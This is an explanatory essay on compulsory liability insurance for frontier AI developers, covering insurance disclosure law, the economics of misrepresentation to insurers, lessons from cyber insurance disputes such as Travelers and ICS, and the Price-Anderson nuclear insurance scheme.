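# Compulsory Liability Insurance and Honest Disclosure of AI Risk

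## How insurance rewards true statements and punishes false ones

Liability insurance pays the damages that a policyholder comes to owe other people, in return for regular payments to the insurer. Car owners, doctors, factories and shipping companies buy it. Many countries forbid some of them to drive, practise or sail without it. Insurance required by law is called compulsory insurance, and the rule requiring it is called a mandate. Legal scholars and people in the insurance business have proposed a mandate for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

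Compulsory insurance is appealing partly because it provides money for victims and partly because it could reveal information about risk. An insurer sets its price from what the applicant tells it, and may refuse to pay if an important statement was false. A developer that had to buy cover would seem to have a reason to describe its risks honestly, and the insurer would have a reason to check. A regulator, or an international agency watching developers in several countries, might then rely on the insurers' findings instead of gathering everything itself. How well this works depends on how strong the developer's reason for honesty is, which is a matter of insurance practice, contract law and some arithmetic.

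### From application to claim

A company that wants insurance fills in an application. An underwriter, the person at the insurer who judges risks, reads the answers, may ask for more information, and decides whether to offer a policy, on what conditions and at what price, called the premium. In the simplest case, the premium equals the probability of a loss times its size, so a 2% yearly chance of a $1bn loss gives a "fair" premium of $20m a year. Real premiums are higher because they also cover staff, profit and a margin for error.

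Policies rarely cover the whole loss. Suppose a developer's policy has a deductible of $10m and a limit of $500m above that, and a court orders the developer to pay $1bn. The developer pays the first $10m, the insurer pays the next $500m, and the developer pays the remaining $490m. A policyholder's request for payment is called a claim. The insurer investigates the claim and, in liability insurance, usually also pays for the policyholder's legal defence.

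Insurers limit how much they will cover on any single risk, and the total they are able and willing to cover is the market's capacity for that risk. An insurer can take on more by buying its own insurance from a reinsurer. The *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* point out that, under British law, the insurer is then the applicant and owes the reinsurer the same full account of the risk.

An insurer that cannot tell good risks from bad ones faces adverse selection, the tendency of those with the worst hidden risks to buy the most cover. Suppose half the applicants have a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $1bn loss and the other half have a 2% chance. If the insurer charges everyone the average expected loss, $12.5m, the safer companies pay two and a half times their own expected loss, and some of them leave. The remaining pool is riskier, so the price rises towards $20m. A mandate stops companies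 from dropping below the legal minimum of cover, but the safer ones keep subsidising the dangerous ones until the insurer can tell them apart. It can do that by studying the companies, or by asking them about their risks and punishing false answers.

Insurers also face moral hazard, the loss of care that follows when someone else bears the cost of an accident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists their usual defences: deductibles, premiums based on each policyholder's risk, monitoring, safety conditions, and refusal to pay when the policyholder breaks the terms. (Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but it did not fund the article.) Most of these defences depend on accurate information about what the policyholder is doing.

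The main economic argument for a mandate concerns judgment-proof companies, which owe more in damages than their assets can cover, so further liability no longer deters them. Suppose a developer has $200m of assets and a 2% yearly chance of causing $1bn of harm. The expected harm is $20m a year, but the developer's own expected cost is only 2% of $200m, or $4m, because the victims bear the rest. It would refuse to spend $10m a year on a safeguard that removed three quarters of the risk, because the safeguard would save it only $3m a year, even though it would prevent $15m of expected harm. It would also refuse to buy full insurance, which would cost $20m a year. If insurance were compulsory and correctly priced, the safeguard would cut the developer's premium from $20m to $5m and so be worth buying. This works only if the insurer knows whether the developer has the safeguard.

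### What an applicant must volunteer

The English law of disclosure goes back to a dispute over insurance for a fort in Sumatra. In September 1759 the governor of Fort Marlborough, a pepper-trading post of the East India Company, wrote to his brother in London asking for insurance against the fort's capture by a European enemy. The underwriter Charles Boehm signed a policy for £10,000 in May 1760. French troops had already taken the fort, but the news had not reached London, which was six to eight months away by sail. When it did, Boehm refused to pay, arguing that the governor had withheld what he knew.

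The historian Robin Pearson recounts in *Carter v Boehm* that the governor received a letter in August 1759 with word that the French had considered attacking the fort the year before but had dropped the plan. The governor and a colleague had also warned the Company's secret committee that the fort could not hold out against the French. Boehm had heard about neither the letter nor the warning.

Lord Mansfield, the chief justice who decided the case in 1766, explained that insurance needs a special rule because the facts that determine the risk "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only" (quoted in Tilley, 2016, *French attack heralds hallmark of British law*). The underwriter has to trust the applicant, and if the applicant withholds such a fact, even by mistake, the underwriter takes on a different risk from the one he thought he was accepting. This principle, called utmost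 good faith, binds both sides. Boehm, the underwriter, nevertheless lost. He knew that he was insuring the governor, that the governor must know the state of the fort and could not properly reveal it, and that people familiar with Indian affairs knew the fort was weak. He was also as well placed as anyone to judge French naval plans. Mansfield held that by signing "without asking a question" when he knew all this, Boehm had taken the uncertainty on himself.

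The case therefore obliges applicants to disclose what only they know, but it gives little help to an insurer that takes the premium, asks nothing and complains after the loss. The governor's lawyers also argued, as the Court of King's Bench's *Carter v Boehm* records, that an applicant must reveal facts, "not the ideas or speculations which he may entertain" about them. Mansfield likewise treated the governor's fear of a French visit as speculation.

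In the United Kingdom, the *Insurance Act 2015* governs disclosure for business insurance. Before the contract is made, the applicant must give the insurer a "fair presentation of the risk". This means disclosing every material circumstance that the applicant knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask more questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's judgement about whether to take the risk and on what terms. For a frontier developer, a failed safety test or an unpublished incident would plausibly qualify. So might the concern that led the developer to seek insurance, since the Act lists such concerns as an example of what may be material.

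For this purpose, a company "knows" what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. That alone would leave a gap in a laboratory where the engineers understand the dangers best, so Parliament partly closed it. A company also "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it would reveal, and someone who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. According to the *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes*, courts might not expect the search to extract an employee's admission of his own negligence. The notes also rule out a "data dump" that buries the underwriter in undigested material.

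Unless the insurer asks, an applicant need not disclose some facts, including anything that lowers the risk, anything the insurer already knows or should know, and anything the insurer has waived. For example, a developer need not volunteer that AI models sometimes produce false statements, because that is common knowledge.

Whether or not the insurer asked for it, a material statement of fact must be substantially correct, while a statement of expectation or belief need only be made in good faith. If an AI developer reports that its model failed a test twice, it is stating a fact. Its estimate that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% is a belief, so an insurer seeking a remedy over that estimate would have to show that the developer did not honestly believe it.

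American law varies by state, and New York's rule is fairly typical. Section 3105 of its Insurance Law, *Representations by the insured* (2014), defines a representation as a statement of past or present fact that the applicant makes to obtain the policy. A false representation defeats the policy only if it was material, meaning the insurer would have refused to make "such contract" had it known the truth. Courts look at how the same insurer treated similar applicants. The law firm Hinshaw, comparing the states, describes the practical test as whether the insurer would have issued the same policy at the same premium. If not, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, treating it as if it had never existed.

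Several frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Insurance Code requires each party to an insurance contract to volunteer, in good faith, any fact it knows and believes to be material if the other party cannot find it out. An insurer that fails to follow up on an obvious hint may lose its right to the information. But under section 339, neither party has to reveal its "own judgment upon the matters in question", even when asked. A developer could apparently refuse to tell an underwriter how dangerous its own staff think its next model is. So an underwriter who wants to hold a developer to its answers has to ask about tests, incidents and safeguards, and estimate the risk alone.

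The British duty also applies only at certain times: before the contract begins, at each renewal, and whenever the parties vary the policy. A developer that trains a far more capable model three months into the policy year does not have to make a new presentation under this duty until the next of those times. An insurer that wants to know sooner must write a reporting condition into the policy.

### Fraud, carelessness and honest mistakes

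Legal systems agree on how to treat insurance applicants who lie, but not on how to treat those who misstate a risk without lying. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, if the applicant knew that its presentation was unfair, or did not care, the insurer may avoid the contract, refuse all claims and keep the premium. The insurer must prove that state of mind to use these remedies. For any remedy, it must also show that it would have declined the risk or offered different terms if the presentation had been fair.

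For careless and innocent failures, the British remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth. If the insurer would have declined the risk, it may refuse all claims but must return the premium. If it would have added an exclusion, the policy is treated as containing that exclusion. If it would have charged more, it may reduce the claim payment in proportion. In an example from the Act's official notes, an insurer that charged £10,000 but would have charged £15,000 may cut the payment by a third. Before this reform, British insurers' only remedy for any breach was to avoid the whole contract.

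Parts of the United States still work roughly that way. In California an insurer may rescind a policy even for unintentional concealment. Hinshaw cites a New York appeal court that allowed rescission for an innocent misstatement, though New York requires intent before a health insurer may void a medical policy. The strict rule can be harsh. Lando (2016), in *Optimal Rules of Negligent Misrepresentation in Insurance Contract Law*, describes a woman who had seen a psychiatrist as a teenager and later denied any nervous disorder when she applied for life insurance. She died in an unrelated car accident, and the court voided the policy anyway. At the other extreme, German law does not let an insurer reduce the payment at all for ordinary negligence.

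Economists have mostly favoured strict rules, because a heavy penalty for misrepresentation deters high-risk applicants from posing as low-risk ones, which lets the insurer offer cheap cover to low-risk applicants. Lando's model supports a more lenient rule when applicants may misjudge their own risk and the insurer can check claims at low cost. The first condition certainly holds for frontier AI, where developers disagree widely about how dangerous their own systems are. A strict rule would leave an honest developer unsure whether its policy would remain valid in a dispute over what it should have known, but a lenient rule encourages dishonest developers to claim that their lies were mistakes.

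### What a lie is worth

The developer with a 2% yearly chance of causing a $1bn loss could, as above, buy a safeguard and cut its fair premium from $20m to $5m. It could also get the same $15m reduction by leaving the risk unchanged and giving the insurer answers that make it look like 0.5%. It might do this without stating a probability, by leaving out a failed test or describing a monitoring system that it does not run.

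Fear that the insurer will discover a false answer and rescind the policy might deter an applicant from lying. Insurers do not usually check every answer in advance. In a Cato Institute article, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe a cheaper practice, "ex post underwriting". The insurer accepts the applicant's answers unless something looks odd, and examines them closely only if the policyholder later makes a claim. Few policyholders do, so the insurer investigates few applications, yet every applicant knows that it could lose the whole policy over a false answer.

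Let *v* be the probability that, after a loss, the insurer discovers the falsehood, proves it and rescinds. The lie then has an expected yearly cost of

0.02 × *v* × (the extra amount the developer must pay itself).

If the applicant has ample assets and the policy would have covered the full $1bn, the extra amount is $1bn and the expected cost of lying is $20m × *v*. The lie saves $15m, so it loses money only if *v* is above 0.75. Even if an insurer found nine falsehoods in ten and won four out of five of the resulting disputes, *v* would be 0.72 and lying would still be slightly profitable. For an applicant that reports a fraction *f* of its true risk, *v* has to exceed 1 − *f*, so bigger lies require a higher *v* to be unprofitable, although a gross lie is presumably easier to find.

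If the developer instead has only $200m, it can lose only that $200m when the insurer rescinds. The lie then costs at most 2% of $200m, or $4m a year, against the same $15m saved, so lying is profitable even if the insurer catches every lie. The victims collect $200m of the $1bn that the court awarded them. Rescission punishes them more than it punishes the liar, which is one reason lawmakers who make insurance compulsory often restrict the insurer's right to use it against victims. Every such restriction lowers *v* further, unless the insurer can recover the money from the policyholder afterwards.

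The choice of legal remedy changes how much a rich developer stands to gain or lose from a false statement, but it makes little difference to a poor one. Lando compares several legal rules, and the table applies the main ones to the same example, assuming that the insurer always discovers the false statement. To deter the false statement, a remedy must cost the developer more than the $15m that the statement saves.

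| Remedy for the false statement | Insurer pays on the $1bn loss | Expected yearly cost to a developer with ample assets | Expected yearly cost to a developer with $200m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescission | Nothing | $20m | $4m |
| Refusal only if the misstated risk caused the loss | Nothing in three cases out of four | $15m | $3m |
| Reduction in proportion to the premium | $250m | $15m | $4m |
| Deduction of the unpaid premium | $985m | $0.3m | $0.3m |
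| No reduction | $1bn | $0 | $0 |

Proportionate reduction is the British remedy for careless and innocent errors. Under it, a developer that understates its risk in this way neither gains nor loses if discovery is certain, because it pays a quarter of the price and gets a quarter of the cover. If it has any chance of escaping discovery, it gains on average. The prospect of a $750m bill might still deter a developer that dislikes risk. But a liar who can pass for careless has much less to fear than one whom the insurer can prove dishonest, and dishonesty is hard to prove when the risk is poorly understood. Either remedy would bankrupt the developer with $200m, so the difference doesn't matter to it.

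The problem gets worse as losses grow. Suppose a developer with $5bn of assets and a $1bn policy causes $10bn of harm. It goes bankrupt whether the insurer pays, leaving it owing $9bn, or rescinds the policy, leaving it owing $10bn. Whenever a loss exceeds the policy limit and the company's assets combined, rescission takes away nothing that the owners would have kept. The threat of rescission is strongest for medium-sized losses, which the company could survive with insurance but which would hurt it badly without. It is weakest for the largest losses, the tail risks that worry people most about frontier AI.

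This arithmetic leaves out several things that might still keep a developer honest. Lying to an insurer can be a crime, managers may care about their reputations and jobs even when the company's losses are capped, and a developer caught lying will struggle to buy cover again. But a 2% yearly risk of a loss leaves about an 82% chance of ten years without one, and an insurer that checks disclosures only after a claim would not check them in that time. A manager who expects to leave in three years may not worry much about being caught.

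Checking a developer's statements before the policy begins looks much better than checking them after a claim. The saving that Ben-Shahar and Logue describe from waiting depends on having many applicants and few claims. Only a handful of frontier developers would apply, each for a very large policy, so an insurer could afford to investigate all of them. Under a mandate, an insurer that finds a false statement at this stage can also refuse cover, and without cover the developer may not operate. This penalty does not depend on the developer's assets, but it works only if the inspection finds the false statement and no other insurer will provide cover with fewer questions.

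### Whether insurers reduce harm

An insurer benefits from true answers whether or not they make anyone safer. Legal scholars have argued for years over whether insurance makes its customers more careful.

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, make the optimistic case that insurers have reason to find cheap precautions and reward them with lower premiums, because they gather more data than most government agencies, lose money when they misjudge a risk, and compete for customers. A company facing a vague threat of lawsuits learns from its insurer what a particular safety measure is worth. The version for the Cato Institute gives the examples of pollution insurers that send engineers to examine landfills and an insurance industry that has helped write fire codes and test cars for crashworthiness. Ben-Shahar and Logue also report some direct evidence that workplaces became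 safer where insurers tied the price of workers' compensation cover to each employer's accident record, especially among larger firms.

One objection from the best-known critics, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022), is that insurance weakens the policyholder's own motive for care, and much of what insurers do only restores some of it. A deductible makes an insured company more careful than it would be with full cover, but not necessarily more careful than it would be with no insurance. The critics' examples, as Trout summarises them, include insurers that underpriced risks to win market share, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. This last practice weakens the hope that insurers will bring the truth to regulators, because an insurer wants to know about its customer's failings but also pays when a court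 hears about them.

The baseline objection is weaker for a judgment-proof company, which already takes too little care and so has less care to lose. This strengthens the case for requiring thinly capitalised developers to carry insurance. But the favourable evidence comes mostly from fields such as workplace injury, where accidents happen every week and insurers soon learn which employers are dangerous and which precautions work. An insurer of catastrophic AI risk would have almost no losses to learn from. Trout argues that insurers sometimes reduce harm, depending on the risk, the policyholder and the insurance market, but that they won't reduce it much for frontier AI unless lawmakers intervene.

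## Cyber insurance: security questionnaires and a voided policy

Cyber insurance pays a company's costs when intruders break into its computers, and often the damages it owes to people whose data they stole. It is probably the closest existing parallel to insuring AI developers, because in both cases the technology changes quickly and the underwriter has to judge systems that are hard to inspect from outside. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington in October 2012 to discuss how to make the market grow. The government hoped insurers would use their claims records to find out which security measures worked, and then give discounts to companies that adopted them.

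### The policy that Travelers voided

In March 2022 International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois with 150 employees, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy. Travelers asked whether ICS required multi-factor authentication (MFA) for "administrative or privileged access", and ICS answered yes. MFA requires users to supply something besides a password to log in, such as a code from a phone. According to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, a law firm's reading of the court papers, ICS also completed a separate attestation that MFA protected all administrators' access to its "endpoints/servers". Reed Smith (2022), another law firm, writes that the attestation also covered email and remote access to the network. The company's president signed both the application and the attestation.

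The $1m policy took effect on 4 April. In May, intruders got into ICS's servers and installed ransomware, software that locks up data until the victim pays. ICS reported the attack, and Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had MFA only on its firewall. On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy and declare that it need not pay or defend any claim. The dispute ended on 26 August, when the two companies jointly asked the court to treat the policy as void "from its inception", with no cover for "any person or entity" (Insurance Journal, 2022). That wording would also have prevented anyone with a claim against ICS over the attack from recovering under the policy. Each side paid its own costs.

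Travelers therefore got the policy voided in just over seven weeks, but no judge decided whether ICS's answers were false or whether anyone there knew that they were. Taft thought the insurer's case was weaker than it looked. The question on the application never mentioned servers, and a jury might have counted a security badge for the server room as a second factor. The president had also certified the answers only to the best of the signatory's knowledge and belief. In Illinois, an insurer that accepts such wording must prove that the applicant knew the answers were false, so a president who had never asked the engineers about them might have kept the policy.

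Travelers also had good reason to check before it sold the policy. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) mentions an earlier attack, in December 2020, in which hackers got in with an administrator's username and password. MFA on administrators' accounts is meant to stop that kind of break-in. ICS disclosed the attack when it applied and said it had since improved its security. Travelers says it learned of the gap in ICS's MFA only when it investigated the second attack.

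Other insurers have used security answers in the same way. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016), Columbia Casualty asked a California court to rescind a policy it had sold to Cottage Health, a hospital operator, and to make Cottage repay money already spent on a lawsuit. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, Columbia argued that a careless misstatement voided the policy even if Cottage had not meant to deceive. The blog warns policyholders about "post-loss underwriting", another name for the ex post underwriting that Ben-Shahar and Logue describe.

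Insurers can also attach a smaller penalty to a missing safeguard. Taft's *Policyholder Files Suit for Cyber Attack* describes a dispute in which the insurer had offered to remove a cap on its extortion cover if the applicant put MFA on its systems. After an attack, the policyholder sued, arguing that it had put MFA in place and that the cap did not apply. Less was at stake than in the ICS case, but the parties still argued after the loss about a fact the insurer could have checked beforehand.

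### What the answers are worth

A cyber underwriter usually starts with a questionnaire. Marsh, a large insurance broker, has one that insurers accept as an application. It asks hundreds of questions about safeguards such as backups, software updates and staff training. For the safeguards it cares about most, the insurer may also require a signed attestation like the one ICS completed. Some insurers also scan the applicant's internet-facing systems and continue to monitor them during the policy.

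Marsh's parent company has tested the questionnaire by comparing customers' answers with their later insurance claims. It gives each safeguard a "signal strength". *No MFA, No Policy*, a blog post by the login software seller Secret Double Octopus, defines this as the probability of a breach claim among companies that answered no, divided by the probability among those that answered yes. A value of 2 means that companies that answered no were twice as likely to make a breach claim.

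For the first study, Marsh McLennan (2023) used answers from American and Canadian customers. The best predictor was automated hardening, which means applying standard secure settings to servers and operating systems. Companies that did this were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. The result surprised the researchers, because insurers had most often recommended three other safeguards, including MFA. Insurers had sold cyber cover for years and were apparently still asking most about the wrong safeguards. However, the correlation may partly reflect that companies with hardened servers are careful in other ways too.

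A second study, in August 2025, covered thousands of organisations and found smaller differences. According to Marsh, those that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Reinsurance News reports that each 25% increase in the share of computers running intrusion-detection software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. It also reports that forms of MFA that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their login details) were associated with a 9% lower likelihood than other forms.

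By then, asking applicants only whether they used MFA was nearly useless. Hinton (2026) reports in *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* that 90% to 100% of applicants in almost every group now answer yes. Suppose companies without MFA are twice as likely to have a breach. A yes then indicates a risk one third below average if half of applicants say yes, but less than 5% below average if 95% do, which is too small a difference to justify much of a discount.

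False answers weaken the signal further. Suppose that 60 companies in 100 have a safeguard and a 1% yearly chance of a breach, while the other 40 lack it and have a 3% chance. If all of them answer truthfully, the signal strength is 3. If 30 of the 40 falsely say yes, the average risk among companies that said yes rises to about 1.7%, and the signal strength falls to 1.8. An insurer with thousands of customers will notice that companies that said yes have more breaches than expected. It will raise their premiums without finding out who lied, so the honest companies will pay for the others. The insurer also can't tell from these figures whether the safeguard is weak, or strong but falsely claimed by many applicants.

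Applicants have a stronger incentive to lie when insurers refuse to cover anyone without MFA, as Travelers says it would have refused ICS. A false yes then gets the applicant a policy, which may be worth much more than a discount.

A truthful yes can also mislead the insurer. Hinton describes a manufacturer that required MFA on every account and still lost £150,000. The company allowed codes sent by text message, and an attacker intercepted the finance chief's login and arranged fraudulent transfers. In an October 2026 paper with contributions from several insurers, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law proposes asking which accounts need MFA, which methods the company allows and whether a second person must approve changes to payment details. These seem like better questions, though the center worked with Yubico, which sells the kind of security keys the paper recommends.

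Scans let insurers rely somewhat less on what applicants say about themselves. Trout (2026), who works for an AI insurer, says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers now continuously scan policyholders for weaknesses and get information from the cloud companies that host policyholders' systems. Travelers advertises this kind of monitoring with the story of a customer whose remote-access passwords appeared for sale on a criminal marketplace. Travelers warned the customer within minutes and, by its account, averted a ransomware attack that would have cost at least $250,000. It also says that organisations that engage with its services are 20% less likely to have a breach and have 27% lower claim costs. But these figures come from the seller, and companies that act on their insurer's warnings were probably more careful to begin with.

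A scan from outside might not have revealed the problem at ICS. The company had MFA on its internet-facing firewall, and the unprotected servers were behind it. To find them, Travelers would have needed access to the internal network or an employee willing to demonstrate a login.

### Findings that nobody writes down

In the United States, the threat of lawsuits makes it harder for insurers to learn from the investigation after an attack, which ought to be their best chance to find out which safeguards failed. Attorney-client privilege keeps a lawyer's communications with a client confidential, and it extends to consultants whom the lawyer hires to help give legal advice. Work-product immunity, a related rule, protects documents that a party prepares because it expects to be sued. Companies therefore often have a lawyer hire and supervise the technical investigators. If a company shows the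 investigators' report to an outsider, it may lose the protection, and the people suing it can then demand the report.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". After two court cases in 2020, many lawyers had lost confidence that they could keep such reports secret. When lawyers did allow a report, nearly all helped draft it, and they had investigators reword passages that might support a lawsuit. Lawyers also often told investigators not to recommend improvements.

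The interviews show how the practice affects insurers, though the researchers acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common it is. Lawyers routinely refused to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police. Those who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to insist on no report at all. So an insurer may pay for both the investigation and the lawyer who runs it, yet never see the results in writing. The insurer saves money on the current lawsuit but loses the information it needs to price the next policy.

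The law might allow policyholders to share more with their insurers than their lawyers do. Under the "common interest" doctrine, a policyholder can show privileged material to someone on the same side of a dispute without losing the privilege, and courts generally accept this when a liability insurer is helping to defend a claim. But Schwarcz and colleagues found no case that settled whether the doctrine applies to cyber insurers after a breach, so a cautious lawyer will not risk a client's privilege by relying on it.

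A missing report also makes the next application less informative, even if everyone is honest. A manager who never learned why the last attack succeeded can truthfully say that she knows of no remaining weakness. The British duty to make a reasonable search does not help much if there is no report to find.

Routine tests carry a different risk, because the results may not be privileged. When people sued the health insurer Premera over a 2015 breach, the court ruled that Premera's security audits from the two previous years were not privileged because they were part of normal business. An AI developer's regular safety tests would probably be treated the same way. Underwriters could then ask for the results without causing the developer to lose any privilege, but the developer would know that any failure it recorded might reach a jury. It could respond by testing less or recording less.

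Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the material that breach investigations produce, whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence about what happened. Congress took a step in this direction in 2022 with a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report certain attacks and lets them do so without losing privilege.

### Which failures would recur with AI developers

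*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses the record of cyber insurance to argue that liability and insurance will do little for AI safety. It summarises their longer paper from that August. Cyber insurers lacked data because companies hid incidents they were not legally required to report, and attackers kept changing their methods. Questionnaires did not show how well a company had set up its safeguards, and nobody had good evidence about which safeguards to demand. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. That may keep insurers solvent, but companies get little or no discount for improving their security. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, and would rather have governments require incident reports, tests and audits.

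In an appendix on cyber, Trout replies that insurers have priced the risk fairly well overall. He relies on loss ratios, the claims paid as a percentage of premiums, which insurers typically aim to keep between 40% and 60%. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3bn in 2017, yet the industry's loss ratio that year was 32.4%. Only a few of the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies had ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017. Claims then surged in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic, when companies sent their staff home faster than they could secure their systems. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020 and treat it as proof of how little insurers understood the risk. Even if Trout is right about the cause, earlier claims did not predict the surge.

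Trout concedes that these totals are weak evidence of whether insurers price individual policyholders correctly. They are even weaker evidence of whether applicants are honest, because if the same share of applicants exaggerated their security every year, an insurer could build that into everyone's premium and stay profitable indefinitely.

In his reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout argues that crude premiums would still be useful, because they rise with the scale of a company's activity and so discourage it from taking on too much risk. That may well be true, but an insurer that bases a developer's premium on revenue or number of users can check those figures without asking about safety, and the developer gains nothing by revealing a failed test.

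Some of cyber insurance's failures came from market pressure. Insurers wanted to win customers in a growing business, and brokers and clients pressed them to keep assessments light. The policies were also too small to pay for thorough inspections. If Travelers had charged 2% of the limit for ICS's $1m policy, a $50,000 inspection would have cost more than twice the $20,000 premium. At the same rate, a $500m policy for an AI developer would bring in $10m, and a $500,000 inspection would use only 5% of the premium. But insurers would again face pressure to ask easy questions if several of them competed for the same few developers.

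Cyber policies usually last a year, so an insurer that pays for research into better safeguards may lose the customer, and the benefit of the research, to a rival. An insurer that kept the same few developers for many years would have more reason to invest. Annual renewal does at least make applicants answer the insurer's questions again, which matters when risks change quickly. Hinton reports that phishing, impersonation and transfer fraud made up 17.7% of losses at the cyber insurer Resilience in the first half of 2024 and 85.3% two years later. Frontier AI may change even faster, which strengthens the case for a reporting condition in the policy.

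Shared losses would be a worse problem for insurers of frontier AI developers than they are for cyber insurers. Cyber insurers worry that a single flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud could hit thousands of policyholders at once, so they exclude some catastrophes and limit how much cover they sell. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 American insurance groups have already filed to adopt AI exclusions. An insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful of customers to spread its losses over, and a fault in one widely used model could bring claims from all over the economy against a single policy. The insurer would naturally respond by selling a low limit. But an insurer that can lose at most $100m has much less reason to look for a danger that could cause $10bn of losses than one that would have to pay for them.

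AI underwriters would also find it hard to work out what to ask. Marsh needed claims from many companies to discover that hardening mattered more than the safeguards insurers were recommending. A few developers with almost no claims could not provide that evidence. Trout points out that an insurer can instead attack a live AI system and see how it behaves, which is cheap and does not depend on the developer's word. This is an advantage over cyber questionnaires, at least for dangers that show up in tests of a released model.

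The suppression of written findings is the failure most likely to recur, because it comes from the law of evidence and no improvement in the insurance market would fix it. A developer facing billions of dollars in damages would have more to fear from a candid report than most hacked companies do. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about this, and says the only real remedy is for lawmakers to require transparency and assign liability more clearly. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) similarly suggests that disclosure rules could widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price.

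In cyber, useful information has mostly gone from regulators to insurers. Early policies covered little besides breaches of personal data, because state laws made companies report those breaches and so gave insurers some figures to work with. Insurers have given regulators much less. Before the rules changed for 2024, insurers had to report their numbers of policies and claims, their premiums, and what they spent on losses and legal defence, according to the *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. A regulator can tell from these totals whether an insurer is making money on cyber cover, but not which policyholders have MFA on their servers.

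## Nuclear power: insurers that inspect reactors

Since 1957, American law has required the owners of commercial nuclear reactors to carry liability insurance. The liability insurer's engineers inspect the plants. A second insurer, owned by the electricity companies, covers damage to the plants. The industry also has its own reviewers, who visit every plant and report in confidence. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying much of this arrangement for frontier AI developers.

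### Who pays after an accident

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to generate nuclear power, but electricity companies largely stayed out because, as Trout recounts, they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957. The Act required reactor owners to buy private liability cover, committed the government to pay for damage beyond it, and capped the total at $560m.

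By 1975 insurers were still offering only $125m. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (2005), a legal analysis, Congress then began to replace the government's promise with the industry's own money. After a large accident at any plant, the owners of all the others would also have to contribute, at first $5m per plant. Congress has extended the Act several times, most recently in 2024, by 40 years to the end of 2065.

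The table gives the current limits for one accident. They come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's private insurer | $500m |
| Second | The owners of 95 reactors, up to $158.0m for each reactor | $15.0bn |
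| Surcharge on the second layer | The same owners, up to $7.9m more for each reactor | $0.75bn |
| Anything beyond | Congress decides | No set amount |

The industry's liability for an accident therefore stops at about $16.3bn. The first layer is the most that private insurers will sell, and it rose from $450m to $500m in January 2024. Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and at most $24.7m a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Reitze and Rowe (1987) complained that such deferred premiums create "only the illusion of coverage". No accident has used up the first layer, so owners have never had to pay into the second.

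Suppose an accident causes $10bn of damage. The insurer pays $500m, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $9.5bn, at $100m per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same $100m as an owner whose reactor ran perfectly. The second layer therefore does little to punish a careless operator, but it gives every operator a large stake in how carefully the others behave.

After a severe release, the Act also requires the owner to give up most of its legal defences, so victims' lawsuits no longer depend much on proving that the operator was careless. The operator therefore has less to fear than a hacked company does from an internal report that admits a mistake.

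### A price without accident data

When the Act passed, insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base prices on. They formed pools, in which each member company took a fixed share of every policy. The pools later became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which is now the only seller of this cover in the United States.

The insurers dealt with their ignorance partly by charging first and correcting the price later. Seth Breitmaier, an engineering director at ANI, explains the method in *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast by the insurance broker WTW. ANI puts about 75% of each liability premium into a reserve, which it may use only for losses and related expenses. Ten years later it returns a portion that depends on the whole industry's losses, so operators get back some of the excess if the original price was too high. An insurer of frontier AI developers could use the same method.

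In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1m, or 0.22% of the $500m limit. The price depends partly on how many people live nearby, and valuable property nearby, such as a data centre, can also affect it. ANI's engineers inspect each site and give it a rating factor, which can add a surcharge. Trout reports that this factor correlates with NRC reports and with a safety index from the industry's own reviewers.

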